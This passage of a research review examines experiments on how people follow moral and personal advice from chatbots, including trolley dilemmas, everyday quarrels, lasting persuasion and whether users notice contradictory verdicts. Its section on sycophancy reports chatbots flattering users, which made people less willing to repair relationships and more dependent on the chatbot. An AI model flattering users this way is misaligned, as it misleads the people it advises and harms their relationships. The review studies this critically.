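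*Justification optional* suggests that people might follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Both options in the bridge case are terrible, and any recommendation would spare people from having to choose between them alone. Removing the arguments did not weaken the effect, which suggests that they were not what convinced people. The pattern was the same for the supposed human adviser, so the explanation cannot depend on anything special about chatbots. The paper considers chatbots particularly dangerous because people can so easily get advice from them on almost anything.

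This reading is plausible, but it rests mostly on ruling out alternatives, and at least one remains. Anyone who has just read the dilemma can think of the argument for the sacrifice, that five lives are worth more than one, and the argument against it, that it is wrong to kill someone. The groups given no argument may therefore have had much the same reasons in mind as the others. Everyday quarrels are a better test because the reasons are less obvious, and researchers have used them to compare good reasons with absurd ones and with none. Participants may also have treated the advice as a hint about which answer the researchers expected.

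### Whether chatbots still take sides

The follow-up notes that ChatGPT had by then stopped taking sides on this case. Later tests suggest that whether it takes sides depends on how the user asks. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the comparison by Pfeffer and colleagues, in which GPT-4o had approved of pulling the switch much less often than a reasoning model. He used their original prompt, which names the trolley problem without describing it, and three variations.

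GPT-4o answered the original question, "Should I pull the lever?", with "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time, and otherwise evaded or refused. It answered "yes" 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever is "morally permissible", and 100% of the time when the prompt described the scene instead of naming the problem.

Himmelreich attributes the low figure to safety training, which he thinks makes the model cautious when someone asks for advice. That caution cannot be the whole explanation, because the prompt that described the scene also asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"). The dilemma's famous name seems to matter too, so a user who describes the dilemma without naming it could get a definite verdict from a model that appears neutral in a standard test.

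The results also weaken the claim that reasoning models generally give more utilitarian answers. In the switch case, all four OpenAI models that Himmelreich tested nearly always approved once the prompt described the scene or asked what was permissible. In the bridge case, GPT-4o never answered "yes" under any of the four wordings, while the reasoning model o3-mini's share of "yes" answers rose from 2% to 71% when the prompt described the scene.

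Nine days before GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time, the same version had answered "yes" to the identical prompt 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that a change in OpenAI's safety filters caused the drop but could not confirm it. These models are now old, and they had to answer "yes" or "no", so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current chatbots would respond.

### A different result in Japan

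Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added the missing group, 111 people in Japan who judged both trolley cases without advice in January 2024. Of these, 50.5% approved of pulling the lever and 22.5% approved of pushing the person off the bridge.

In February, 1,814 other people received advice on one of four tasks, so about 450 people judged each trolley case. The other two tasks were a choice between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, and a choice between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. GPT-4 wrote the advice, and Ikeda used ratings from eight students to choose equally persuasive texts for both sides. Participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT or from an expert, described in the trolley cases as an expert in morality.

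In the switch case, people's judgments moved toward the advice, whichever source it came from. If the effect was similar for both sources and in both directions, the test statistic corresponds to an uptake of about 30 points, close to the rough estimate for the American experiment.

In the bridge case, Ikeda found no significant effect of advice from either source (p = 0.306). With groups of this size, Ikeda would almost certainly have detected an uptake of 38 points but could easily have missed one of 10 points. So the advice may have had a small effect, but almost certainly not one as large as in the first study.

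The unadvised group is a weak baseline because Ikeda did not assign people to it at random. Its members also took part three weeks earlier and did all the tasks in one sitting, starting with the switch case, which may have affected how they judged the bridge case. This makes it harder to tell which advice moved people, but it does not weaken the finding of no effect in the bridge case, because people were randomly assigned to receive advice for or against the push.

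Ikeda also found that, across all four tasks, people who tend to doubt their own decisions were more likely to report that the advice had changed their choice. For ChatGPT's advice, each additional point on a seven-point scale of self-doubt raised the odds by about 35%. Trust in AI made no measurable difference. But Ikeda identified a changed choice by asking people what they would have chosen without advice, and the American results suggest that people answer this question inaccurately. People who doubt themselves may just be more willing to admit that the advice influenced them.

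### What could explain the conflict

In the American bridge case, the moral adviser had an even larger effect than ChatGPT, while in Japan neither ChatGPT nor the expert had a significant effect. Because the results for human advisers also differed, the fact that ChatGPT was new and exciting in December 2022 but familiar by February 2024 cannot fully explain the difference.

Ikeda suggests that logical advice does little to change decisions driven by negative emotions, such as horror at pushing someone to their death. On its own, this doesn't explain why the same kind of advice worked so well in the United States. Ikeda adds that Japanese people may be especially resistant to verbal persuasion when such emotions are involved, and cites earlier work suggesting that emotional appeals are more persuasive in Asia than in the West. The experiment did not test this, since all the participants were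 Japanese and none of the advice was designed to be emotional.

A simpler possibility is that advice works best on people who are undecided. Ostermaier told Jørgensen that he and his colleagues had "a hunch" that this was so. The idea fits the Japanese results, where opinion was evenly split on the switch and fairly clear on the bridge. It would also fit the American results if Americans were more divided about the bridge, but nobody can check that without an unadvised group. An even split also doesn't prove that individuals were unsure, because each half could have held its view firmly.

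The exclusions may explain part of the difference. Ikeda reports no test of whether participants remembered the advice, so inattentive people probably stayed in the analysis and reduced the measured effect. The American analysis excluded them, but may also have excluded people who disagreed with the advice and misremembered it. But both problems should also affect the switch case, where the two studies agree.

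In a third experiment, reported in his University of Regensburg dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) gave nine dilemmas to 1,168 people, mostly students. They received, at random, advice from an AI, the same advice from a human expert, or no advice, so the experiment had a proper control group. The trolley problem was only the practice example, but several of the other dilemmas also involved sacrificing one person for others.

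Advice to follow a moral rule increased the odds of doing so by 75% when it came from the AI and by 78% when it came from the human. In a dilemma that would otherwise split people evenly, either increase would raise the share who follow the rule to about 64%. Advice from either source to choose the greater good had no measurable effect.

Overall, participants' choices matched the AI's advice 55% of the time and the human's 54%. People who ignore randomly assigned advice still match it half the time, so these rates correspond to an uptake of only 8 to 10 points. In the first bridge experiment, the American participants matched ChatGPT's advice 69% of the time. Wolff's average is hard to compare directly with that figure, because two of the eight dilemmas in the final analysis, such as whether to take a train or a bus, involved no moral conflict.

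Wolff suspects that an argument for the greater good can backfire by drawing attention to the harm it requires. The follow-up by Krügel and colleagues supports this idea only slightly. When ChatGPT recommended the sacrifice, 70% of participants approved of it if ChatGPT gave an argument and 77% if it did not. The difference fits Wolff's suspicion but is much too small to explain why such advice had no effect in Wolff's experiment.

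The studies also differ on which advice moves people. If we use Ikeda's 22.5% as a stand-in for the missing American baseline, ChatGPT's advice against the push barely changed approval in the first experiment, while its advice for the push nearly tripled it. Wolff found the opposite, that only advice to follow a rule worked. In another of his experiments, people received advice after deciding. Those who had chosen the greater good in a sacrificial dilemma were especially likely to change their minds when the advice opposed their choice.

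The explanation based on exclusions would be easy to check because Krügel and colleagues offer their data on request. An analysis that included the 1,084 people they left out would show how much of the 38 points depends on excluding them.

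## Whether people follow advice on everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments with volunteers in the UK that used an everyday dilemma. Someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. People are far more likely to ask a chatbot about a dilemma like this than about the trolley problem.

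The researchers wanted to find out whether advice changes people's judgments and why. Someone might weigh a chatbot's reasons and find them convincing, or might defer to it, adopting a view because the chatbot gave it. The difference matters when the advice is inconsistent, because people who defer end up on whichever side the chatbot happened to recommend, while people who weigh its reasons can reject a weak argument for either side.

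### The same advice from a chatbot and a philosopher

In the first experiment, 189 people judged six dilemmas that set their own interest against someone else's. Before each judgment, they read four sentences of advice. Each participant got advice that consistently favored either the selfish option or the generous one. In the laptop dilemma, the selfish advice was that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. The generous advice was that keeping the promise would build trust and bring more joy than the money. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy.

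Participants answered on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous). Those who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read generous advice, depending on the supposed source. This effect did not differ significantly between the sources, even though participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, and as more trustworthy when the advice was generous.

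This experiment was too small to show that the two sources were equally persuasive. Given its margin of error, the effect of the advice could have been up to 13 points larger for one source or 9 points larger for the other. The trolley experiments had more participants and found some signs that people give a chatbot's advice less weight.

The advice also influenced people more on some dilemmas than on others. Among participants who thought it came from ChatGPT, it made a clear difference in only three of the six. Landes and colleagues chose two of those three, the laptop dilemma and one about a used car, for their other experiments. This was a sensible way to study why advice works, but because of it, the later results probably overstate how much advice influences people on a typical everyday question.

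### A chatbot with a record of absurd advice

For the second experiment, the researchers asked 490 people to help test a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with special instructions. Participants first judged either the laptop or the used car dilemma, along with five others. They then asked AdviceAI two questions of their own and read its advice on one of the other dilemmas. Some participants got useful answers, while others got absurd ones. When someone asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the absurd version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants.

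Finally, participants saw the laptop or used car dilemma again, this time with advice that came from the first experiment but was presented as just written by AdviceAI. The table shows how their judgments changed, as calculated from the published statistical model.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After generous advice | After selfish advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more generous | 18 points more selfish | 24 points |
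| Absurd | 11 points more generous | 18 points more selfish | 29 points |

The final advice had at least as much influence after absurd answers as after useful ones. The difference in influence could be due to chance, but the margin of error makes it unlikely that the absurd answers reduced the chatbot's influence by more than about 5 points. This is much firmer evidence than the comparison between ChatGPT and the philosopher.

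Participants noticed the absurdity. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the quality of the absurd version's first answers at −33 and the useful version's at 38. At the end, they also said they were less willing to follow the absurd version's advice, although it had moved their judgments as much as the useful version's advice had.

Accepting sensible advice from a source that has just talked nonsense can be reasonable, because a reader can judge the new advice on its merits. Participants seem to have forgiven the chatbot quickly, since the absurd version's rating rose to about 1 after a single sensible answer. But a chatbot's past contradictions are much harder to spot than advice about potted plants, and people who forgive obvious nonsense may forgive contradictions too.

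### Good reasons, absurd reasons and no reasons

In the third experiment, AdviceAI gave useful answers throughout, and its final advice to all 663 participants was to choose the selfish option. Only the reasons differed:

- **Good reasons:** the selfish advice from the first experiment.
- **No reasons:** a recommendation to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma to make the text about as long as the others.
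- **Absurd reasons:** claims that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, that aliens might abduct the seller as a reward, and that fortune-telling squirrels approve.

The recommendation without reasons made judgments 7 points more selfish, while absurd reasons made them 7 points more generous. Landes and colleagues report only a combined figure of 8.4 points for good reasons and no reasons, which implies a shift of about 10 points for good reasons alone. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not significant.

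They conclude that people do defer to a chatbot, but only after a quick check. People adopt advice that "seems good enough" without being convinced by its reasons, and reject advice that has something obviously wrong with it. The researchers compare this to how people glance over a chatbot's computer code or routine email for anything that might backfire before trying it.

Landes and colleagues consider this a bad way to settle moral questions. They argue that it would be odd to believe eating meat is wrong solely because a friend says so, and that people who adopt views this way don't develop their own moral understanding. Some philosophers object less to deferring to an adviser whose moral judgment is better than one's own. But that defense requires a reliable adviser, and a chatbot that reaches opposite verdicts on the same case can't be right both times.

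### What the design cannot rule out

In the third experiment, the best estimate is that good reasons added about 3 points to the effect of the recommendation. The margin of error allows for as many as 7, which would double that effect, so the experiment does not show that good reasons are useless.

The supposedly good reasons were also fairly weak. In the first experiment, readers rated the quality of the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the generous advice. Better reasons might have had a larger effect.

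Another problem is that the dilemma itself includes the main reason for the selfish option, the extra $100. As in the trolley experiments, people who got a recommendation without a reason may have supplied the reason themselves. To avoid this, researchers would need a dilemma where most people would not think of the best argument on their own.

The third experiment also had no group that judged the dilemma twice without any advice. If judging it again was enough to make people 5 points more selfish, for example, the bare recommendation would have caused only 2 of the 7 points attributed to it, and the absurd reasons would have pushed people 12 points the other way instead of 7. The second experiment doesn't have this problem, since it compared people who received opposite advice. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about that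 result.

People can also move the slider without changing their decision. Whether the advice came with good reasons or none, the average judgment moved from 25 to 17, which is still on the side of keeping the promise. Some participants may have moved the slider because they thought the researchers expected it, since they answered the same question again right after reading the advice.

Asking participants directly would not have shown whether the advice influenced them. Most said it had not affected their answer, and they were equally likely to say so in all three groups, even though the groups' answers had moved in different directions. People in the trolley experiments were similarly poor at recognizing the influence of advice.

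### How long the influence lasts

Landes and colleagues measured judgments only within a single session. The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* tested 53 young adults in Hong Kong and retested 47 of them about two weeks later.

Participants rated how immoral an action was on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In half of the conversations, the chatbot followed instructions to argue against their rating, defending the action if the rating was above 5 and criticizing it if the rating was below 5. In the other half, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

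| Average rating of immorality | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The results support the claim that the shift lasted, but not the researchers' claim that it grew stronger over the two weeks. The standardized effect size did grow, but the ratings themselves changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points after the first session, which could easily be chance.

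Some of the shift may also have happened without any persuasion. People who give an unusually low or high rating tend to give a more typical one the next time, and the chatbot always argued in that same direction. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their averages mix high and low ratings, so the drift would largely cancel out. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. However, the neutral chats can't show whether the chatbot's arguments mattered or whether discussing the case for five minutes was enough.

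The influence was deliberate, so an ordinary chatbot's effect may be weaker and shorter-lived. The change was also mostly limited to the question the chatbot had targeted. Participants also rated how severely the person should be punished, and the overall effect on those ratings was small at first and gone two weeks later.

### When the advice changes during the session

If influence can last, it matters what happens when the same adviser later recommends something else. The 62 military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* faced this situation after working with an assistant for three months in a command-and-control course. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21.

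At the end, the cadets faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all 6 million soldiers to save all the civilians to sacrificing all 4 million civilians to save all the soldiers. After their first choice, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which favors sacrificing the civilians. After they chose again, the same assistant recommended minimizing civilian deaths.

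The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 cadets. Of those 30, 28 changed their choice again after the second recommendation, and 16 returned to their original choice. Some cadets who had ignored the first recommendation also changed their choice after the second, and everyone who changed at this stage moved toward protecting civilians.

By the end, 20 cadets had a different answer from their first one, and 19 of them had become more protective of civilians. So nearly all the lasting changes matched the most recent advice rather than the advice before it.

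It is less clear whether this was obedience. Most cadets had initially leaned toward protecting civilians, so the second recommendation gave many of them a reason to return to their own view. One explained the final choice with the words "This was my original answer." Every cadet received the recommendations in the same order, so we can't tell whether they would have abandoned their original view as readily if the advice to minimize total deaths had come last.

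The assistant also named a new goal when it changed its recommendation, whereas a chatbot that reverses its verdict when a user just repeats the question offers no such explanation. The cadets' flexibility may therefore have been a reasonable response to two different considerations, and it doesn't show how people would react to a plain contradiction.

At first, the robot changed 49% of choices and the human changed 48%. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the true difference could be as large as 26 percentage points in either direction. As in the laptop experiments, the advice influenced choices despite distrust. Several cadets criticized the robot in their written explanations, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

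### Advice that flatters the asker

People who ask a chatbot about their own quarrel have more at stake than participants who judge someone else's laptop sale, and they may also get advice that favors them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

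In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit in which the forum had blamed the narrator. They read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a flattering chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do, and others used one that flattered less.

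All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows the estimated effect of flattery on these ratings.

| Experiment | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to an AI or a human (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
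| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Flattery had less effect on people considering their own conflicts than on people considering imagined ones, and its effect on their willingness to repair the relationship was roughly half as large or less. People know much more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does, and their views of them may be more settled. The experiments differed in other ways, but the pattern is a good reason not to assume that large effects in hypothetical cases will be as large in real life.

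Telling participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a human made no significant difference. A friendly tone did not matter either, so the endorsement itself seems to have caused the effect. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain the effect by keeping users' attention on their own side of the conflict.

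Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This weakens the idea that a quick quality check protects people from bad advice. Such a check catches absurd replies about sentient laptops, but flattery seems to pass it easily.

In the imagined conflicts, people received either a flattering reply or one that sided against them, so it is unclear whether flattery made them more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologize. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. Two of its studies also include a chatbot that challenges the user. But it is mainly about how people feel about contact with other humans, not whether they make up after a quarrel.

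A chatbot's inconsistency could do damage if both people in a quarrel consult it. When tested with both sides of the same conflict, some chatbots often told both people they were not at fault. Each person would then be a little less inclined to apologize, without knowing that the other had received the same reassurance. This remains a prediction, because even in the live chat, the researchers measured only what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later apologized.

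### What people do after the conversation

The best evidence on whether people act on chatbot advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, the researchers had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. The researchers told participants that the advice came from an AI and should be treated with caution. Two to three weeks later, they asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

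Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. People evidently act on chatbot advice quite readily, and they are somewhat more likely to report doing so when it concerns a personal problem.

The 75.6% figure doesn't measure how much the chatbot changed people's behavior, because someone who already planned to talk things over with a partner could truthfully report following advice to do so. Participants also steered the conversation, so they may have drawn out the advice they wanted. To measure the effect of advice as the trolley experiments did, researchers would have to advise some people to do one thing and others the opposite. Luettgau and colleagues didn't do this, and it would be hard to justify with serious personal problems.

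Participants were more likely to report following advice that had surprised them. This suggests that some of the advice made a difference, because surprising advice is less likely to match what they had already planned. But this is only a correlation, and all the behavior was self-reported. Some participants may have misremembered, or said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

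People did not seem more careful when more was at stake. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and found no clear link between these ratings and whether people followed the advice. More than 60% reported following even high-stakes advice. However, most participants brought fairly minor issues, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as whether to end a marriage.

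People were also more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, though the evidence is weaker than in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The chatbot's overall sycophancy score was not clearly related to whether people followed its advice. The researchers found the link with flattery when they looked at separate parts of the score, an analysis they had not planned, and they didn't control how flattering the chatbot was.

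After two to three weeks, participants who had discussed a personal problem were no better off than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than people who did not, but this was just as true in the control group.

The trial randomly varied whether the chatbot had access to users' personal details and survey answers. When it did, 77.7% of users reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The difference is small, but the chatbots people use every day may have access to months of conversations.

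*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use, not personalization. The conversations could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other humans for advice. This matters for inconsistent advice because talking to a friend who disagrees is one of the few ways to find out that the chatbot could have reached a different verdict.

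## Whether users notice the inconsistency

Most users have little chance to notice a chatbot's inconsistency, because each normally sees only one answer. People who post on r/AmItheAsshole can see commenters disagree. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) draws the same contrast for computer security advice, where models can give good answers that still vary from run to run. Forum members can challenge and refine each other's advice, but a chatbot user typically gets advice one-on-one.

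A chatbot's answer seldom indicates that it could have been different. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that when models have to choose between two patients who need the same kidney, they usually pick one and express indecision far less often than people do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think, though they did not test it, that users assume a verdict doesn't depend on how they present the case.

Users question some of what chatbots tell them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify people's replies to chatbots in about 98,000 real conversations. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. But a reply such as "Are you sure?" stays in the same conversation, where the model's earlier verdict is still part of its input. The study did not look at whether people asked again in a new chat,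 which they would have to do to get a second, independent verdict.

### How many times someone would have to ask

Suppose a user does ask the same question again, each time in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off. If p is the share of runs that end in "for", the chance that n runs include both verdicts is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers "for" 90% of the time, a user who runs the question five times has only a 41% chance of seeing both verdicts. The user would need 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

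| Share of runs "for" | Both verdicts in 5 runs | Average runs until both appear | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 3 | 6 |
| 80% | 67% | 5 | 14 |
| 90% | 41% | 10 | 29 |
| 99% | 5% | 100 | 299 |

Asking twice is much more likely to reveal the inconsistency to some users than to others. If a chatbot gives one verdict 90% of the time and the opposite verdict 10% of the time, one user in ten gets the rarer verdict first, and a second run will contradict it 90% of the time. The other nine have only a 10% chance of a contradiction, so for most people the second answer seems to confirm the first.

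Most questions are also less evenly balanced than these. In the Reddit study, three identical runs disagreed on only 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model. Someone who routinely asked everything three times would usually conclude that the chatbot was consistent, and might then trust it on the few hard cases where it wasn't.

Some evidence suggests that repetition reassures people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT and then retry the same questions using follow-up prompts. Confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8. Some participants said they became more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer, and others said they became less confident because it changed its answer. But participants changed their final answer in only three cases.

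Rewording a question would reveal more contradictions than repeating it, because a chatbot's answers vary with wording as well as at random. These contradictions would also be easier to explain away, since a user who gets a new verdict after rewording may reasonably think the new version brought out something important.

### Detecting, distrusting and discounting

Users who detect that a chatbot's advice varies may also distrust the chatbot, thinking less of it as an adviser, or discount its advice, giving it less weight in their own judgment. These responses are easy to confuse, but only discounting makes the advice less influential. Users can detect the inconsistency, or even distrust the chatbot, without discounting what it tells them.

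The clearest evidence comes from a study of a chatbot that gave wrong answers rather than inconsistent ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it defended the correct answer every time for some students and the wrong answer every time for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

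In one experiment, 128 students never learned which answers were correct. Those with a consistently wrong chatbot still sensed a problem, rating how often it had been wrong at an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the consistently right one. They also rated it slightly less reliable, though that difference could be due to chance. But 89% of them adopted its final answer, compared with 90% of those whose chatbot had always been right.

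The fifth question was one the students had been unsure about, which may be why nearly all of them gave in. A later experiment instead used a question that each student had answered correctly and with great confidence:

| Students talked out of a correct answer | Chatbot previously right | Chatbot previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never told the correct answers | 38% | 48% |
| Told the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |

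In these experiments, people quickly learned to discount a bad adviser, but only when someone showed them the correct answers. People rarely get such answers to moral questions, and Jones and colleagues count interpersonal matters among those that may never be decisively resolved. Seeing a chatbot contradict itself could serve as a warning instead.

Other studies have found similar gaps between the three responses. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how their trust had changed after a chatbot gave them made-up information. Of these users, 49% said it hadn't changed, while 31% described a significant loss. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people asked questions about research papers using an interface that showed the evidence behind each claim in the chatbot's answer. They trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface but did not rely on it significantly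 less, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate change. In the laptop experiments, people distrusted a chatbot that had given absurd advice, but this did not weaken its influence on them.

### What happens when people see several answers

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed each of 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, GPT-4's answers to one question in three formats: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in matching colors. The researchers asked them to imagine that they had put the question to the model ten separate times.

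The format had no significant effect on trust ratings, but with 19 people spread over four questions, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The interviews are therefore more informative. Participants compared the answers and used agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. One person with a logic puzzle was inclined to trust the single answer "because I don't know any better", but decided after seeing several that the model had no idea what it was talking about.

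Agreement among answers is a risky guide to which one is correct. One paper prints ten answers to a puzzle that asks which of three women has an elder brother. Eight of them begin by naming Keira, which is wrong because she is the oldest in her family.

A larger experiment tested whether conflicting answers change what people believe. Its 252 participants, from the United States and Britain, first guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-written answers. Some answers named the United Kingdom, which is correct, and others named Germany. Participants who saw conflicting answers rated the AI as less capable, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and did slightly better on questions about what they had read.

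They also gave the AI's answer less weight. Among people who read three answers and had first guessed something else, 19 of 21 (90%) switched to the AI's answer when all three agreed. When one of the three differed, 38 of 54 (70%) switched to the majority answer. These groups are small. Some participants said they had simply counted the answers.

Contradictions within a single answer have a similar effect. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions with two possible answers, each accompanied by an answer from a fictitious AI called Theta. Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations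 and 83% of those with consistent explanations. But the contradictions were accidental and occurred in three particular questions, so something else about those questions could explain the difference.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, removed this weakness by adding the contradictions deliberately. In their experiment with 604 people, the AI, Theta, was right half the time, whether or not its answer contradicted itself. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones, which is 35 and 12 percentage points above the 50% expected from people who ignored Theta. By that measure, a visible contradiction removed almost two thirds of Theta's influence.

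Some participants had first watched a video, under five minutes long, that explained language models as machines. They agreed with 87% of consistent answers but only 57% of inconsistent ones, an uptake of about 14 points for the inconsistent answers. The video seems to have made people react more strongly to the contradictions, perhaps because they were more likely to notice them, but it did not make them more skeptical in general.

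These results are encouraging because they suggest that people discount advice when they can easily see that it contradicts itself. But every contradiction in the experiments with Theta appeared within one short answer. A contradiction between two private conversations is much harder to see, and Kim and colleagues expect contradictions to have little effect if people can't easily spot them.

### Whether the results carry over to moral questions

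Most of these experiments used factual questions, where readers can tell that two conflicting answers, such as Germany and the United Kingdom, can't both be right. Readers may not see conflicting moral advice as a malfunction. If a chatbot answers "apologize to your brother" one time and "you did nothing wrong" another, a reader may decide that the case is hard and that both views are reasonable.

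The interviews by Swoopes and colleagues offer a little support for this. Four participants had a question that called for advice instead of facts, about how a senior engineer can best maintain a healthy work-life balance. The researchers report that this group was more welcoming of disagreement between the answers. One participant trusted the model more after seeing several answers, saying "I can always find some information that I really approve of." Another complained of conflicting advice, such as whether to keep strict working hours or be more flexible. Four people are too few to settle the matter, their question was hardly a moral dilemma, and the answers agreed on the main point, which was to set boundaries.

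The first participant's remark suggests another risk, which is that people who see both verdicts may keep the one they like. Someone who hopes to avoid apologizing could keep asking until the chatbot agrees, and then feel that they had consulted an adviser. Noticing the inconsistency would then make the advice more useful as an excuse without making it less influential.

People sometimes value moral advice that goes against their own leanings. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favored, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third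 appealed to the participant's values but recommended the other option. When participants chose which adviser they would rather ask, they picked the third 40% of the time and each of the others roughly 30% of the time.

So disagreement doesn't necessarily put people off when the reasons appeal to their values. The preference was modest, however, and the researchers used a questionnaire to infer which option each person's values favored, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. More importantly, the three advisers had different names and colors, so their disagreement was like that of three friends with different opinions. A single adviser that changes its mind for no reason gives people grounds to doubt all of its verdicts.

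### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given people contradictory verdicts on the same dilemma from one chatbot and measured the effect on their judgment. A few have come close. The military cadets received two conflicting recommendations from one assistant, but it named a new goal when it changed its advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot made the same people stricter about some actions and more lenient about others, but it argued in only one direction about each. Participants rated it no more or less convincing than a chatbot that made neutral small talk. The researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, although these ratings test awareness only indirectly.

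In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged the trolley problem and then read a model's argument for the other side. About 32% reversed their verdict in the switch case and 37% in the bridge case. A single opposing argument can therefore change many people's minds, but these results don't show how people would respond if the same model had first argued for their original view.

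To fill the gap, researchers could start with everyday dilemmas on which a current chatbot's verdicts really do split, so that every answer they show is genuine. Participants would judge a dilemma and then read one of the following, chosen at random:

- a single answer
- two answers from one chatbot that reach the same verdict
- two answers from one chatbot that reach opposite verdicts, in random order
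- the same two opposite answers, presented as coming from two different chatbots

Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of the contradiction from the effect of reading more text. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether people treat an inconsistent adviser differently from two advisers who disagree.

Researchers can easily measure detection and distrust by asking participants whether the answers agreed and how much they trust the chatbot. Discounting is harder to measure, partly because people are poor at judging whether advice has influenced them. Looking at their final judgment of the dilemma would not be enough either, because two opposite answers could cancel out even if participants gave both full weight.

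A better measure would use a second dilemma. The same chatbot would give each person a single answer, randomly for or against, and the researchers would compare how often each group followed the advice. If people who had seen the chatbot contradict itself followed it less often, that would mean they had learned to discount its advice. Repeating the procedure with factual questions would show whether contradictions matter less when the subject is moral.

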